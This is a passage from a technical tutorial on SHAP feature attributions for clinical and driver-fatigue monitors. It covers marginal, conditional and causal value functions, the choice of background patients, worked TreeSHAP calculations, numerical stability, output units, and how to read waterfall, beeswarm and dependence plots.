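Their second test, which is more informative, used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it also credited the dropped ones. But marginal SHAP did about as well with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic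 net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore sometimes change the model instead of switching to conditional SHAP.

An engineer tracing a monitor's false alarm needs to know which inputs the program used, which favours marginal SHAP values. A clinician asking which readings carry information about the danger has reason to prefer conditional values. This way of choosing has less support for tree ensembles, because Chen and colleagues tested only linear models. Marginal SHAP values for a linear model depend only on the average of each feature, but in a model with interactions they also depend on which values the program combines.

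### Impossible patients

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 80/45 and a background patient's is 165/95. If the systolic pressure is known and the diastolic is left out, marginal filling takes the diastolic from the background patient, which gives a reading of 80/95. Nobody can have this reading, because systolic pressure is the peak during a heartbeat and diastolic pressure is the low point between beats. The program still runs the classifier on it and includes the result in the average.

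Suppose a tree splits patients with a systolic pressure below 90 by whether their diastolic pressure exceeds 60. The impossible patient, at 80/95, would fall in the same leaf as real patients with pressures such as 85/65. The leaf's prediction gives no information about a patient at 80/95, but it affects the SHAP values of the patient at 80/45.

Calculated columns and repeated readings cause the same problem. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that is the product of two others, a relationship that marginal filling almost always breaks. In Karim and colleagues' table, a patient with a heart rate of 120 and a systolic pressure of 80 has a shock index (the first divided by the second) of 1.5, but marginal filling could leave those two values in place and set the index to 0.6. In Baek and colleagues' table of readings taken every two seconds, it could produce a child whose saturation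 goes from 90% to 99% and back to 90% within four seconds.

A dishonest developer can exploit Kernel SHAP's use of artificial cases. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so the resulting explanations look fair.

Conditional filling would take the missing diastolic pressure from patients with a systolic pressure near 80. This requires a second model of how the readings vary together, and that model's errors affect the explanation. In principle, it needs a distribution of the missing features for every set of known ones. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* simplifies the task by assuming a normal distribution, weighting similar patients more heavily, or combining the two. More recent proposals include *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation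 Models* (2026), which uses models pretrained on tables of data, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which uses copulas, functions that describe the dependence between features separately from each feature's distribution. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP, an apparent shortcut, estimates neither the marginal nor the conditional value function.

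*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the filled-in case as a compromise, so that impossible patients contribute nothing. The attributions then add up to a difference in this product, which is harder to interpret than a difference in risk.

### Compared with whom?

Whichever rule is used, someone also has to choose the background patients. The made-up classifier from the previous section gave a 52% risk to a patient with a saturation of 92%, 26 breaths a minute and a heart rate of 110. Suppose this patient has chronic lung disease and a usual saturation of 92%. The prediction is the same in every row below, but the explanation changes with the background.

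| Background | Average saturation, breaths, heart rate | Risk at baseline | Saturation | Breathing | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 98, 14, 70 | 0.7% | +3.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| The whole ward | 97, 16, 80 | 1.8% | +2.5 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| The patient's earlier hours | 92, 18, 95 | 27% | 0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

The top row explains why this patient is at more risk than a healthy person, and the middle row explains why the patient is at more risk than others on the ward. Saturation is the main reason in both. The bottom row explains what has changed since earlier in the day, and saturation contributes nothing to that change. A nurse deciding whether the patient is getting worse would probably find the bottom row most useful, but it would also show zero contribution from a dangerously low saturation that had stayed constant for hours.

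*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person asking for an explanation should choose the reference cases deliberately, because they determine what the prediction is contrasted with. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the person on anything that can't be changed, so that only changeable features receive credit. Using a patient's own earlier hours as the baseline automatically matches age, sex and height.

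The effect also appears in models trained on data from real people. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) explains the predicted mortality of a 67-year-old man. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex dominate the explanation. The paper points out that doctors are unlikely to make that comparison, and it compares him with men over 60 instead. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), physical activity matters much more when an older man is compared with other older men, because they are less active than the general population.

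Changing the background changes what each patient is compared with, so a tidier plot isn't a good enough reason to do it. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) raised the share of patients with the rarer outcome in the background from 8.8% to 50%. Most of the points that had looked out of line with the overall pattern disappeared, which the paper reports as an improvement. But the new SHAP values compare each patient with a group in which the outcome is more than five times as common as in the original data.

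### Objections that remain under either rule

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22 because marginal filling relies on cases the model was not trained on, while conditional filling requires more modelling and gives credit to features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues reply that each rule is meaningful in its proper context. Their reply addresses the objection about unused features, but it does not address some of Kumar and colleagues' other objections.

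SHAP values can depend on which columns count as players. Suppose an alarm sounds only if saturation is low and breathing is fast, each is true of half the patients, and the two are independent. For a patient with both, the output is 1 and the baseline is 1/4, so each feature gets 3/8. Now add a second column that duplicates the breathing rate. Under conditional filling, saturation's value rises to 5/12 and each breathing column gets 1/6, or 1/3 in total. Saturation now gets more credit than breathing, although neither the alarm nor the patient has changed. Under marginal filling, a copy that the model doesn't read gets zero and the other values don't change.

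Another objection applies even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. This happens because the expected product is zero until the last feature is known, and each feature is equally likely to be last.

SHAP values also don't show what to change. Kumar and colleagues consider a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a SHAP value of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the highest possible, even though the positive SHAP value may suggest that raising x further would help.

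### Bringing in causes

Several methods use causal knowledge to try to settle how correlated features should share credit. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies them to models with many genetic features. In the example with x₁ and x₂, asymmetric values with conditional filling are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ if x₁ causes x₂. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ must come first, and the values are 0.2 for x₁ and 1.8 for x₂, so 90% of the credit goes to a feature the model never uses.

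*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes the value function to the model's average output after an intervention on the known features. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the numbers entered into the program, whereas *Causal Shapley Values* intervenes on the features themselves, so any features they influence change too. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 2 raises the average x₁ to 1.8, and the SHAP values are 1.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ leaves x₁ at its average, and the values are 2 and 0. The causal rule therefore matches conditional SHAP when x₂ causes x₁ and marginal SHAP in the other two cases.

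The do-Shapley value goes further and replaces the model's output with the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

SHAP values based on each measurement's causal effect on the patient's actual condition no longer explain the classifier. If the condition is sepsis, a fever gets a value of zero because cooling the patient doesn't remove the sepsis, even though the fever may be an excellent reason for the alarm.

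*cc-Shapley* (2026) shows how the two causal methods can disagree about a suppressor, a feature that helps a model correct another reading. For example, a motion sensor could help a monitor discount false drops in saturation. *cc-Shapley* finds that causal Shapley values "falsely" give a suppressor negative relevance. This negative relevance is false as a statement about the outcome but accurate as a statement about the model, which lowers its estimate when the suppressor is high.

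Computing do-Shapley values requires a diagram of the causal relations. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that this diagram is known and that the data can determine the effects of the interventions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) makes the values easier to calculate and the second assumption easier to check. If x₁ affects the outcome only through x₃, then once x₃ is fixed, fixing x₁ as well changes nothing. Many sets of features therefore have the same value, which needs to be computed only once. With d features, the number of distinct values ranges from about d to 2ᵈ, depending on the diagram. Witter and colleagues also prove that if the data determine the effect of intervening on each feature alone, the data determine the effect of intervening on any set of features.

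Drawing the causal diagram remains the hard part in physiology, because these methods don't allow causal loops. In a patient breathing without a ventilator, rising carbon dioxide speeds up breathing, and faster breathing lowers carbon dioxide. To represent this without a loop, the diagram needs separate entries for carbon dioxide and breathing rate at every time step.

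## How SHAP values are computed for decision trees

Computing SHAP values directly from the definition is impractical when there are many features, and estimating them by sampling leaves random error. For tree ensembles, two algorithms compute exact values quickly, because each path through a tree tests only a few features. Path-dependent TreeSHAP accounts for unknown features using the training-sample counts stored in the tree, while interventional TreeSHAP replaces them with values from background patients. The two algorithms can therefore give different SHAP values for the same alarm.

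### Why trees need so few evaluations

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the running time of the direct calculation as O(TL2ᴹ). T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree, and M is the number of features, which can form 2ᴹ sets. The O means that the formula shows how running time grows, leaving out constant factors. For Baek and colleagues' model, which has 184 features and 2,000 trees with up to 32 leaves each, the direct calculation takes on the order of 10⁶⁰ steps. Path-dependent TreeSHAP runs in O(TLD²) time, where D is the greatest depth of any tree. With a depth of five, it takes about 1.6 million steps.

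The formula no longer includes the number of features, for two reasons. First, each tree is a sum of simple rules, one per leaf, that give the leaf's value to the cases that reach it and zero to all others. By additivity, a program can explain each leaf of each tree separately and add the results. Second, a leaf five splits deep depends on at most five features, so the other 179 or more get zero from it, and the program has to consider at most 32 sets of features for that leaf.

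Lundberg, Erion and Lee took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Sampling is far slower if the estimates have to be precise. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) calculated that low-noise sampled values would have taken almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data, which had 333 features and 10,745 visits.

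### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

A made-up monitor estimates a patient's risk with a single tree. If oxygen saturation is 94% or above, the output is 0.1. If it is below 94%, the tree tests the breathing rate and gives 0.8 above 24 breaths a minute and 0.4 otherwise. The training data contain 100 patients:

| Saturation | Breaths per minute | Patients | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 or above | 24 or below | 76 | 0.1 |
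| 94 or above | Above 24 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Below 94 | 24 or below | 10 | 0.4 |
| Below 94 | Above 24 | 10 | 0.8 |

The average output is 0.2. For a new patient with low saturation and fast breathing, the output is 0.8, so the two SHAP values must add up to the difference, 0.6.

To find v for a set of known features, path-dependent TreeSHAP starts at the top of the tree. Where the tree tests a known feature, the program follows the patient's branch. Where it tests an unknown feature, the program follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it. It then adds up the leaf values, each multiplied by the weights on its path:

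- Neither known: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2
- Saturation known: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6
- Breathing known: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24
- Both known: 0.8

Saturation adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.56 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.48. Breathing adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.12.

Listing every set is easy with two features, but longer paths require a shortcut. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) has the notation that shows it most clearly. With no features known, the leaf with output 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the average. Making a feature known multiplies this contribution by a fixed factor. If the patient passes every test of that feature on the path, the factor is 1 divided by the product of the shares of the branches that follow those tests. If the patient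 fails any of them, the factor is 0. Here the factor is 1/0.2 = 5 for saturation and 1/0.5 = 2 for breathing, so with both known, the contribution is 0.08 × 5 × 2 = 0.8, the leaf's full output.

The weight of a set in the Shapley formula depends only on how many features it contains, so the program can add up all the sets of each size. Multiplying out (1 + 5y)(1 + 2y) gives 1 + 7y + 10y², where the coefficient of each power of y is the total for all sets of that size. A path with 20 features has about a million sets but only 21 totals. To find this leaf's contribution to saturation's value, the program removes saturation's factor, which leaves 1 + 2y. The sets of size zero and one each have weight 1/2, so the weighted total is 1.5. Multiplying this by 0.08 and by 5 − 1, the relative change when saturation becomes known, gives 0.48. The other two leaves contribute +0.08 and −0.08, which cancel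 out, so saturation's value is 0.48.

The original program keeps an equivalent list of totals as it moves down the tree. A routine called EXTEND adds a feature to the list at each split, and another called UNWIND removes one. At each leaf, the program removes up to D features in turn, and each removal takes up to D steps, which accounts for the D² in the running time.

The SHAP library still offers a quicker approximation, the Saabas method, as an option. It follows only the patient's path through the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature just tested. In the example, it gives saturation 0.4 and breathing 0.2. Because it uses only one order of the features, it can violate consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee show this with a tree that outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else, where all four combinations are equally common. The tree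 tests fever first, and the Saabas method gives cough a credit of 40. They then add 10 to the output for every patient with a cough, which makes cough matter more. The new tree tests cough first, and cough's Saabas credit falls to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

### Interventional TreeSHAP

Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP values by comparing the patient with one background patient at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a full proof that the method works. The program starts at the top of the tree. As long as both patients would take the same branch, it follows only that branch, since no mixture of their readings could lead down the other.

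Where the two patients part, the program follows both branches. On one of them, it records that the tested reading must come from the patient, and on the other that it must come from the background patient. If the path has already assigned that feature to one of them, the program follows only that person's branch. Each leaf it reaches therefore has two lists: a features that must come from the patient and b features that must come from the background patient. Only one way of mixing the listed readings leads to the leaf, so the sum over sets shrinks to a single term. Every feature on the patient's list gains

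(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! × the leaf's value,

and every feature on the background patient's list loses

a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! × the leaf's value.

Compared with a background patient who has normal saturation and slow breathing, the patient in the example gets these contributions:

| Leaf | From the patient | From the background patient | Saturation | Breathing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | Saturation | −0.1 | 0 |
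| 0.4 | Saturation | Breathing | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | Saturation, breathing | Nothing | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The totals add up to 0.7, the difference between the two patients' outputs. In each comparison with the four patients who have normal saturation but fast breathing, saturation gets 0.7 and breathing gets 0. In each comparison with the ten who have low saturation but slow breathing, saturation gets 0 and breathing gets 0.4. The last ten are on the same side of both limits as the patient, so both features get 0. Averaging over all 100 comparisons gives SHAP values of 0.408 for saturation and 0.192 for breathing.

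The number of steps for each background patient is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees, so the total running time is O(TLB), where B is the number of background patients. The SHAP library's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen ones. For a model the size of Baek and colleagues', each explanation would then take about 6 to 64 million steps, compared with 1.6 million for path-dependent TreeSHAP.

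The computed SHAP values are exact for the background patients supplied, but only estimates for the population those patients come from. In the worked tree, the SHAP value for saturation has a standard error of about 0.02 with 100 randomly chosen background patients and about 0.007 with 1,000.

The counts in the worked tree aren't enough to calculate marginal values without background patients. They show that 80, 10 and 10 training patients reached the three leaves, but not that four of the 80 were breathing fast. CatBoost builds symmetric trees, in which every node at the same level applies the same test. A symmetric version of the worked tree would have four leaves, with counts of 76, 4, 10 and 10, which are enough to calculate the marginal values. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* uses such counts, taken from the whole training set, to calculate the marginal values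 for every leaf in advance. Explaining a new patient's prediction then takes little more than looking up one leaf per tree.

### Three explanations of one alarm

Conditional SHAP gives the patient yet another explanation. Of the 14 patients who breathe fast, ten have an output of 0.8 and four an output of 0.1, so v is 0.6 when only breathing is known. It is also 0.6 when only saturation is known, and the two features share the credit equally. (This treats a reading as known once it is clear which side of the tree's limit it falls on.)

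| | Path-dependent | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, only saturation known | 0.6 | 0.456 | 0.6 |
| v, only breathing known | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| SHAP value of saturation | 0.48 | 0.408 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value of breathing | 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.30 |

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues present path-dependent TreeSHAP as a way to estimate conditional averages. In the table, it matches the conditional rule when saturation is known but the marginal rule when breathing is known, because of the order of the tests. The breathing test is below the saturation test, so its counts cover only patients with low saturation, half of whom breathe fast. The saturation test is at the top, so its counts cover all patients. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore gives the low-saturation branch a weight of 20% even when the patient is known to be breathing fast, although ten of the 14 fast-breathing patients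 (71%) have low saturation.

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue. To correct it, they fit one small tree that imitates the original model. At each split, they train further models to predict, from the known features, which branch a case would take. Considering three related features at a split requires eight models. In their simulations, the method came closer to the true conditional values than several existing methods, but it explains the small tree rather than the classifier that raised the alarm.

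Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of TreeSHAP give different attributions whenever features are correlated, as nearly all physiological measurements are.

### When the same model has a different tree

The monitor in the worked example could instead test breathing first and then saturation on both branches, and every patient would get the same output. The marginal and conditional SHAP values would also stay the same, because they depend only on the model's outputs and the data. But the path-dependent values would change from 0.48 to 0.228 for saturation and from 0.12 to 0.372 for breathing, which would make breathing the main reason given for the alarm.

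Training a random forest could produce the second tree, even though saturation is the better first test for these data. Splitting on saturation leaves a variance of 0.008 in the outputs, compared with 0.022 for breathing. But a random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so some of its trees would test breathing first.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* also gives an example of two trees that compute exactly the same function of two features but test them in opposite orders. The variance left after the first split differs by only about 1% between the trees, so a slightly different training sample could easily change which feature is tested first. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks different features highest in the two trees for at least 27% of cases, while the marginal values are identical.

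This is a serious weakness in an explanation of a monitor. Two patients' path-dependent values at least come from the same trees. But which test the training program happened to put first may partly determine whether the model appears to depend more on saturation or on breathing.

### What the SHAP library does by default

The SHAP library runs both algorithms through one tool, TreeExplainer. Since version 0.47, its default setting has been "auto", which runs interventional TreeSHAP if the user supplies background data and path-dependent TreeSHAP otherwise. Adding background data therefore switches the method without warning. In the worked tree, this would lower saturation's value from 0.48 to 0.408 for the same model, patient and settings.

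TreeSHAP's default method has changed. In 2019, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues described the path-dependent method as the default, but just before version 0.47 the default setting was "interventional". A study that reports only "TreeSHAP with default settings" therefore doesn't identify its method. Readers also need to know the version number and whether the researchers supplied background data. Other choices can determine the method too. TreeExplainer can explain a probability instead of log-odds only with the interventional method, while XGBoost's built-in function for feature contributions computes path-dependent values.

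The library also checks that the SHAP values and the baseline add up to the model's output. This check can catch a faulty calculation, but it can't show which method produced the values. In the worked example, for example, all three pairs add up to 0.6.

### Rounding errors in deep trees

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so even an exact algorithm makes rounding errors. These are usually negligible, but in deep trees they can grow until the SHAP values no longer add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained models with increasingly deep trees on small pictures of clothing, and TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. The totals for sets of each size get very large in deep trees, and TreeSHAP combines them in sums whose positive and negative terms nearly cancel. A small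 relative error in a large term can then exceed the whole result.

Linear TreeShap, a faster variant from 2022, is more prone to numerical error. It reduces the running time from O(TLD²) to O(TLD) by storing the values of a polynomial such as 1 + 7y + 10y² at several points and recovering its coefficients later. Recovering them requires solving equations in which small errors in the stored values can cause large errors in the coefficients. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found that Linear TreeShap's numerical error could be up to 10¹⁵ times as large as that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

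TreeGrad-Shap avoids the coefficients by treating each of the other features as known with probability p. A feature's SHAP value is its expected contribution under this assumption, averaged over p from 0 to 1. In the worked tree, saturation adds 0.4 if breathing is unknown and 0.56 if it is known, so its expected contribution is 0.4 + 0.16p. The average over p is 0.48, the same as the path-dependent value from before.

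Because the expected contribution is a polynomial in p, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can average it exactly from its values at a few points. It needs at most half as many points as there are different features on the longest path, rounded up. The worked tree needs only one point, p = 0.5, which gives an average of 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.48. All the factors in the calculation are positive for p between 0 and 1, so large terms don't cancel.

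Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points, which gives exact values for paths with up to 16 different features. For paths with more features the values are approximate, but in their tests the error stayed at the level of ordinary rounding error even with 48 features on a path. On 12 XGBoost models, the new algorithm was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, and 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the existing GPU version wherever that version could run. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version into their code. The SHAP library uses it too, because TreeExplainer calls XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models.

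Most monitors would gain little from the extra speed. The improvement was smallest for a model with 64 leaves per tree, for which TreeSHAP already took only three milliseconds to explain 1,000 cases. Trees five splits deep, like those of Baek and colleagues, are also far shallower than the trees on which TreeSHAP became unstable. Instability is a greater risk for random forests, whose trees often grow without a depth limit.

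*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to marginal SHAP values and to several other kinds of model. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the program calculates in advance how many points are enough. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics card, and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ took 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers only the error from using fewer points, not the error from rounding or the choice of background patients. In the worked tree, the standard error from using 100 background patients is 0.02, which is 20,000 times the 10⁻⁶ tolerance.

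## Reading SHAP values: units, baselines and plots

A SHAP value has the same unit as the output it explains. For a monitor, that can be log-odds, probability, or something physical such as the percentage of time a driver's eyes are closed. Papers don't always state the unit in their plots and tables.

### Log-odds or probability

A contribution of +1 in log-odds raises a risk of 1% to about 2.7%, and a risk of 50% to about 73%. A contribution of +1 in probability would raise the risk from 0 to 100%. A SHAP value of 0.3 is therefore modest in log-odds but very large in probability.

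The default scale depends on the model. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeExplainer gives log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, but probabilities for scikit-learn random forests. A scikit-learn forest also has a separate output for each class. With two classes, a feature that contributes +0.2 to "drowsy" contributes −0.2 to "awake", so plotting the wrong class reverses every sign. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that with more than two classes, each feature gets one value per class.

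KernelExplainer, the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP, explains whatever function the user supplies. If that function returns probabilities, the SHAP values are in units of probability, unless the user selects the "logit" option, which gives them in log-odds.

Converting a log-odds baseline to a percentage does not give the share of patients whom the model expects to deteriorate. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. Suppose half the patients on a ward have log-odds of −6 (a risk of 0.25%) and half have −2 (12%). The average log-odds is −4, which converts to a risk of 1.8%, but the average risk is 6.1%.

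### A sevenfold difference that may be mostly units

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted deaths among intensive-care patients with sepsis and liver injury. They used LightGBM for deaths within 7 days and logistic regression for deaths within 14 and 28 days. These are the three features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values in each model:

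| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 7 days | Oxygen saturation, 0.455 | INR, 0.344 | Lactate, 0.313 |
| Logistic, 14 days | Haematocrit, 0.065 | Vasopressors, 0.064 | Mean arterial pressure, 0.046 |
| Logistic, 28 days | Haematocrit, 0.060 | Vasopressors, 0.051 | Mean arterial pressure, 0.040 |

(Haematocrit is the share of the blood's volume taken up by red cells, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure.)

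The SHAP value for oxygen saturation in the first model (0.455) is seven times the value for haematocrit in the second (0.065), but the two may be in different units. Yao and colleagues published the values without units, and they used TreeExplainer for LightGBM and KernelExplainer for the logistic models. With the usual settings, TreeExplainer's values would be in log-odds and KernelExplainer's would be probabilities, so 0.065 would mean 6.5 percentage points. That equals about 0.26 in log-odds near a risk of 50%, and about 0.4 near a risk of 20%, so the gap would be less than twofold. Yao and colleagues also published the coefficients of the logistic models, so anyone with the patient data could check this using the SHAP formula for linear models.

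Converting the units wouldn't make the models fully comparable. The 7-day and 14-day models differ in model type and explainer as well as time horizon, so the move from oxygen saturation to haematocrit may have nothing to do with how the illness develops. Yao and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the values across types of model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) sensibly compares explanation methods only when they explain the same output, and rankings only within one model.

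### Waterfall plots

A waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts at the baseline, at the bottom, and each row adds one feature's contribution, shown as a red bar pointing right if positive or a blue bar pointing left if negative. The top bar ends at the model's output. For the three-reading alarm explained earlier, the plot would start at −4, add 0.6 for heart rate, 1.0 for breathing and 2.5 for saturation, and end at 0.1. The rows are sorted from the smallest contribution to the largest, so their order does not show the sequence in which the model used the readings or the patient's condition changed.

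By default, the plot has at most ten rows. Baek and colleagues' monitor has 184 columns, so the plot would show nine features individually and the sum of the other 175 SHAP values in one row. If some of those 175 features added a total of 2 to the log-odds and the rest subtracted a total of 2, that row would show zero.

A waterfall plot also can't show what would happen if a reading changed. The SHAP library's guide *waterfall plot* explains a prediction of whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A capital gain of $2,174 greatly lowers the predicted chance, which seems backwards. Only a plot of many people shows that, in this model, a small gain is a worse sign than no gain.

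### A driver-fatigue model in natural units

In *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability*, Zhou, Alsaid and colleagues (2021) had 20 people sit in a simulated self-driving car for about an hour. An XGBoost model used 11 measurements, including heart rate, breathing and steering, to estimate PERCLOS, the percentage of time over one minute that the eyelids cover more than 80% of the pupil. Because the model predicts this percentage directly, a SHAP value of +10 means that a measurement raised the predicted PERCLOS by ten percentage points.

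The baseline was 22.92. For one moment the model predicted 25.90, about 3 points higher. Heart rate and the variability of breathing raised the estimate, while breathing rate and heart-rate variability partly offset that increase. For another moment the model predicted 88.93, and all the contributions shown were positive. The variability of breathing contributed most to that prediction, although average heart rate ranked first overall.

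A beeswarm plot displays many explanations at once, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for each case. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* guide, a dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value, its colour shows whether the reading was high (red) or low (blue), and dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. In Zhou and colleagues' plot, the dots for average heart rate run from about −40 to +60, and high heart rates tend to be on the left, where they lower the estimate of fatigue. The plot doesn't show which dots in different rows belong to the same case, so a reader can't use it to reconstruct any single explanation.

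Colours are also a poor guide to relationships that change direction. The contribution of heart-rate variability, for example, falls until the reading reaches about 50 milliseconds and then rises. In a beeswarm plot, low and high readings would both appear on the right, and the row would show no clear colour pattern.

A dependence plot shows such a curve, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis and one dot per case. For a logistic regression explained in log-odds with marginal SHAP, the dots form a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the contribution of average heart rate drops steeply between 50 and 55 beats per minute, stays almost flat until 63, and then falls again. Their plots omit the lowest and highest 2.5% of readings. This makes the curves easier to read but hides the model's behaviour at extreme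 readings, which often matters most in a safety monitor.

The steep section may describe a few drivers rather than fatigue in general. The data contain 58,846 one-second rows from only 20 people, and both PERCLOS and the most important features summarise a whole minute, so neighbouring rows are nearly identical. Zhou and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the rows after training it on the rest. They don't describe keeping each driver's rows together, so the training data probably contained near-copies of the test rows. This would help explain why XGBoost accounted for 99% of the variation in PERCLOS when linear regression accounted for 25%. It would also mean that the plots accurately describe a model that had partly memorised its drivers.

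Zhou and colleagues also suggest that music, which raised heart rate by 3 beats per minute in another study, could lower PERCLOS by as much as 40. This treats a slope in the model as the effect of changing a driver's heart rate, but a dependence plot can't show that effect.

### A drowsiness detector tested on new people

In *Validation and interpretation of a multimodal drowsiness detection system*, Hasan, Watling and Larue (2023) recorded brain activity, eye movements and heartbeats from 26 young adults during a 30-minute reaction-time test used as a substitute for driving. Participants rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale every five minutes, and ratings of 7 or more counted as drowsy. The researchers trained a random forest on 25 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each person. Its average sensitivity (the share of drowsy periods it detected) was 70.3%,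 and its specificity (the share of alert periods it correctly classified) was 82.2%.

The standard deviation of the sensitivity was 29.4 percentage points, so the detector probably missed most of the drowsy periods of some participants. The reported specificity may also be too high. It rose from 50.4% with all 22 features to 82.2% with 13 of them. Hasan and colleagues appear to have selected those 13 using everyone's data, including the test participants'.

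Blink duration ranked first. Its dependence plot crosses zero at about 0.147 seconds, so shorter blinks lower the predicted probability of drowsiness and longer ones raise it. Hasan and colleagues call this a cut-off and suggest that a simple detector could use cut-offs from a related kind of plot. But a SHAP value of zero means only that the feature doesn't shift the prediction relative to the baseline. In a linear model, the crossing is always at the feature's average in the background data. A background group with longer blinks would move the crossing, even if the classifier and its alarms stayed the same.

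Dependence plots often use colour to show a second feature. Hasan and colleagues plot theta power, a measure of slow brain waves, and colour the dots by blink duration. Long blinks appear mostly among the high theta readings that raise the prediction, and they conclude that the two signals interact. But this pattern could arise without an interaction if sleepy people tend to have both long blinks and high theta power. Dots of different colours at different heights for the same theta reading would be evidence of an interaction.

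### Interaction values

SHAP interaction values measure this directly. For features i and j, the interaction value is

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (2(n − 1)!)] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out both.

The second bracket is the amount that the two features contribute jointly beyond the sum of their separate contributions. The 2 in the denominator splits this amount equally between φᵢⱼ and φⱼᵢ. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interaction values.

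For the tree monitor in the previous section, with path-dependent TreeSHAP, the bracket is 0.8 (both readings known) − 0.6 (only saturation) − 0.24 (only breathing) + 0.2 (neither) = 0.16, so each feature gets 0.08:

| | Saturation | Breathing | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Breathing | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The main effects are on the diagonal, and each row adds up to that feature's ordinary SHAP value. Two-thirds of breathing's contribution comes from its combination with low saturation. An ordinary waterfall plot would show only breathing's total of 0.12.

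Interaction values also explain why fever and cough each got +1 in Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, although either symptom alone scored 5. Each symptom has a main effect of +5 and an interaction value of −4, which add up to +1. But a model with 184 features has 17,020 distinct main effects and interaction values for every alarm, far too many for anyone to read at the bedside.

### Adding up the columns of one signal

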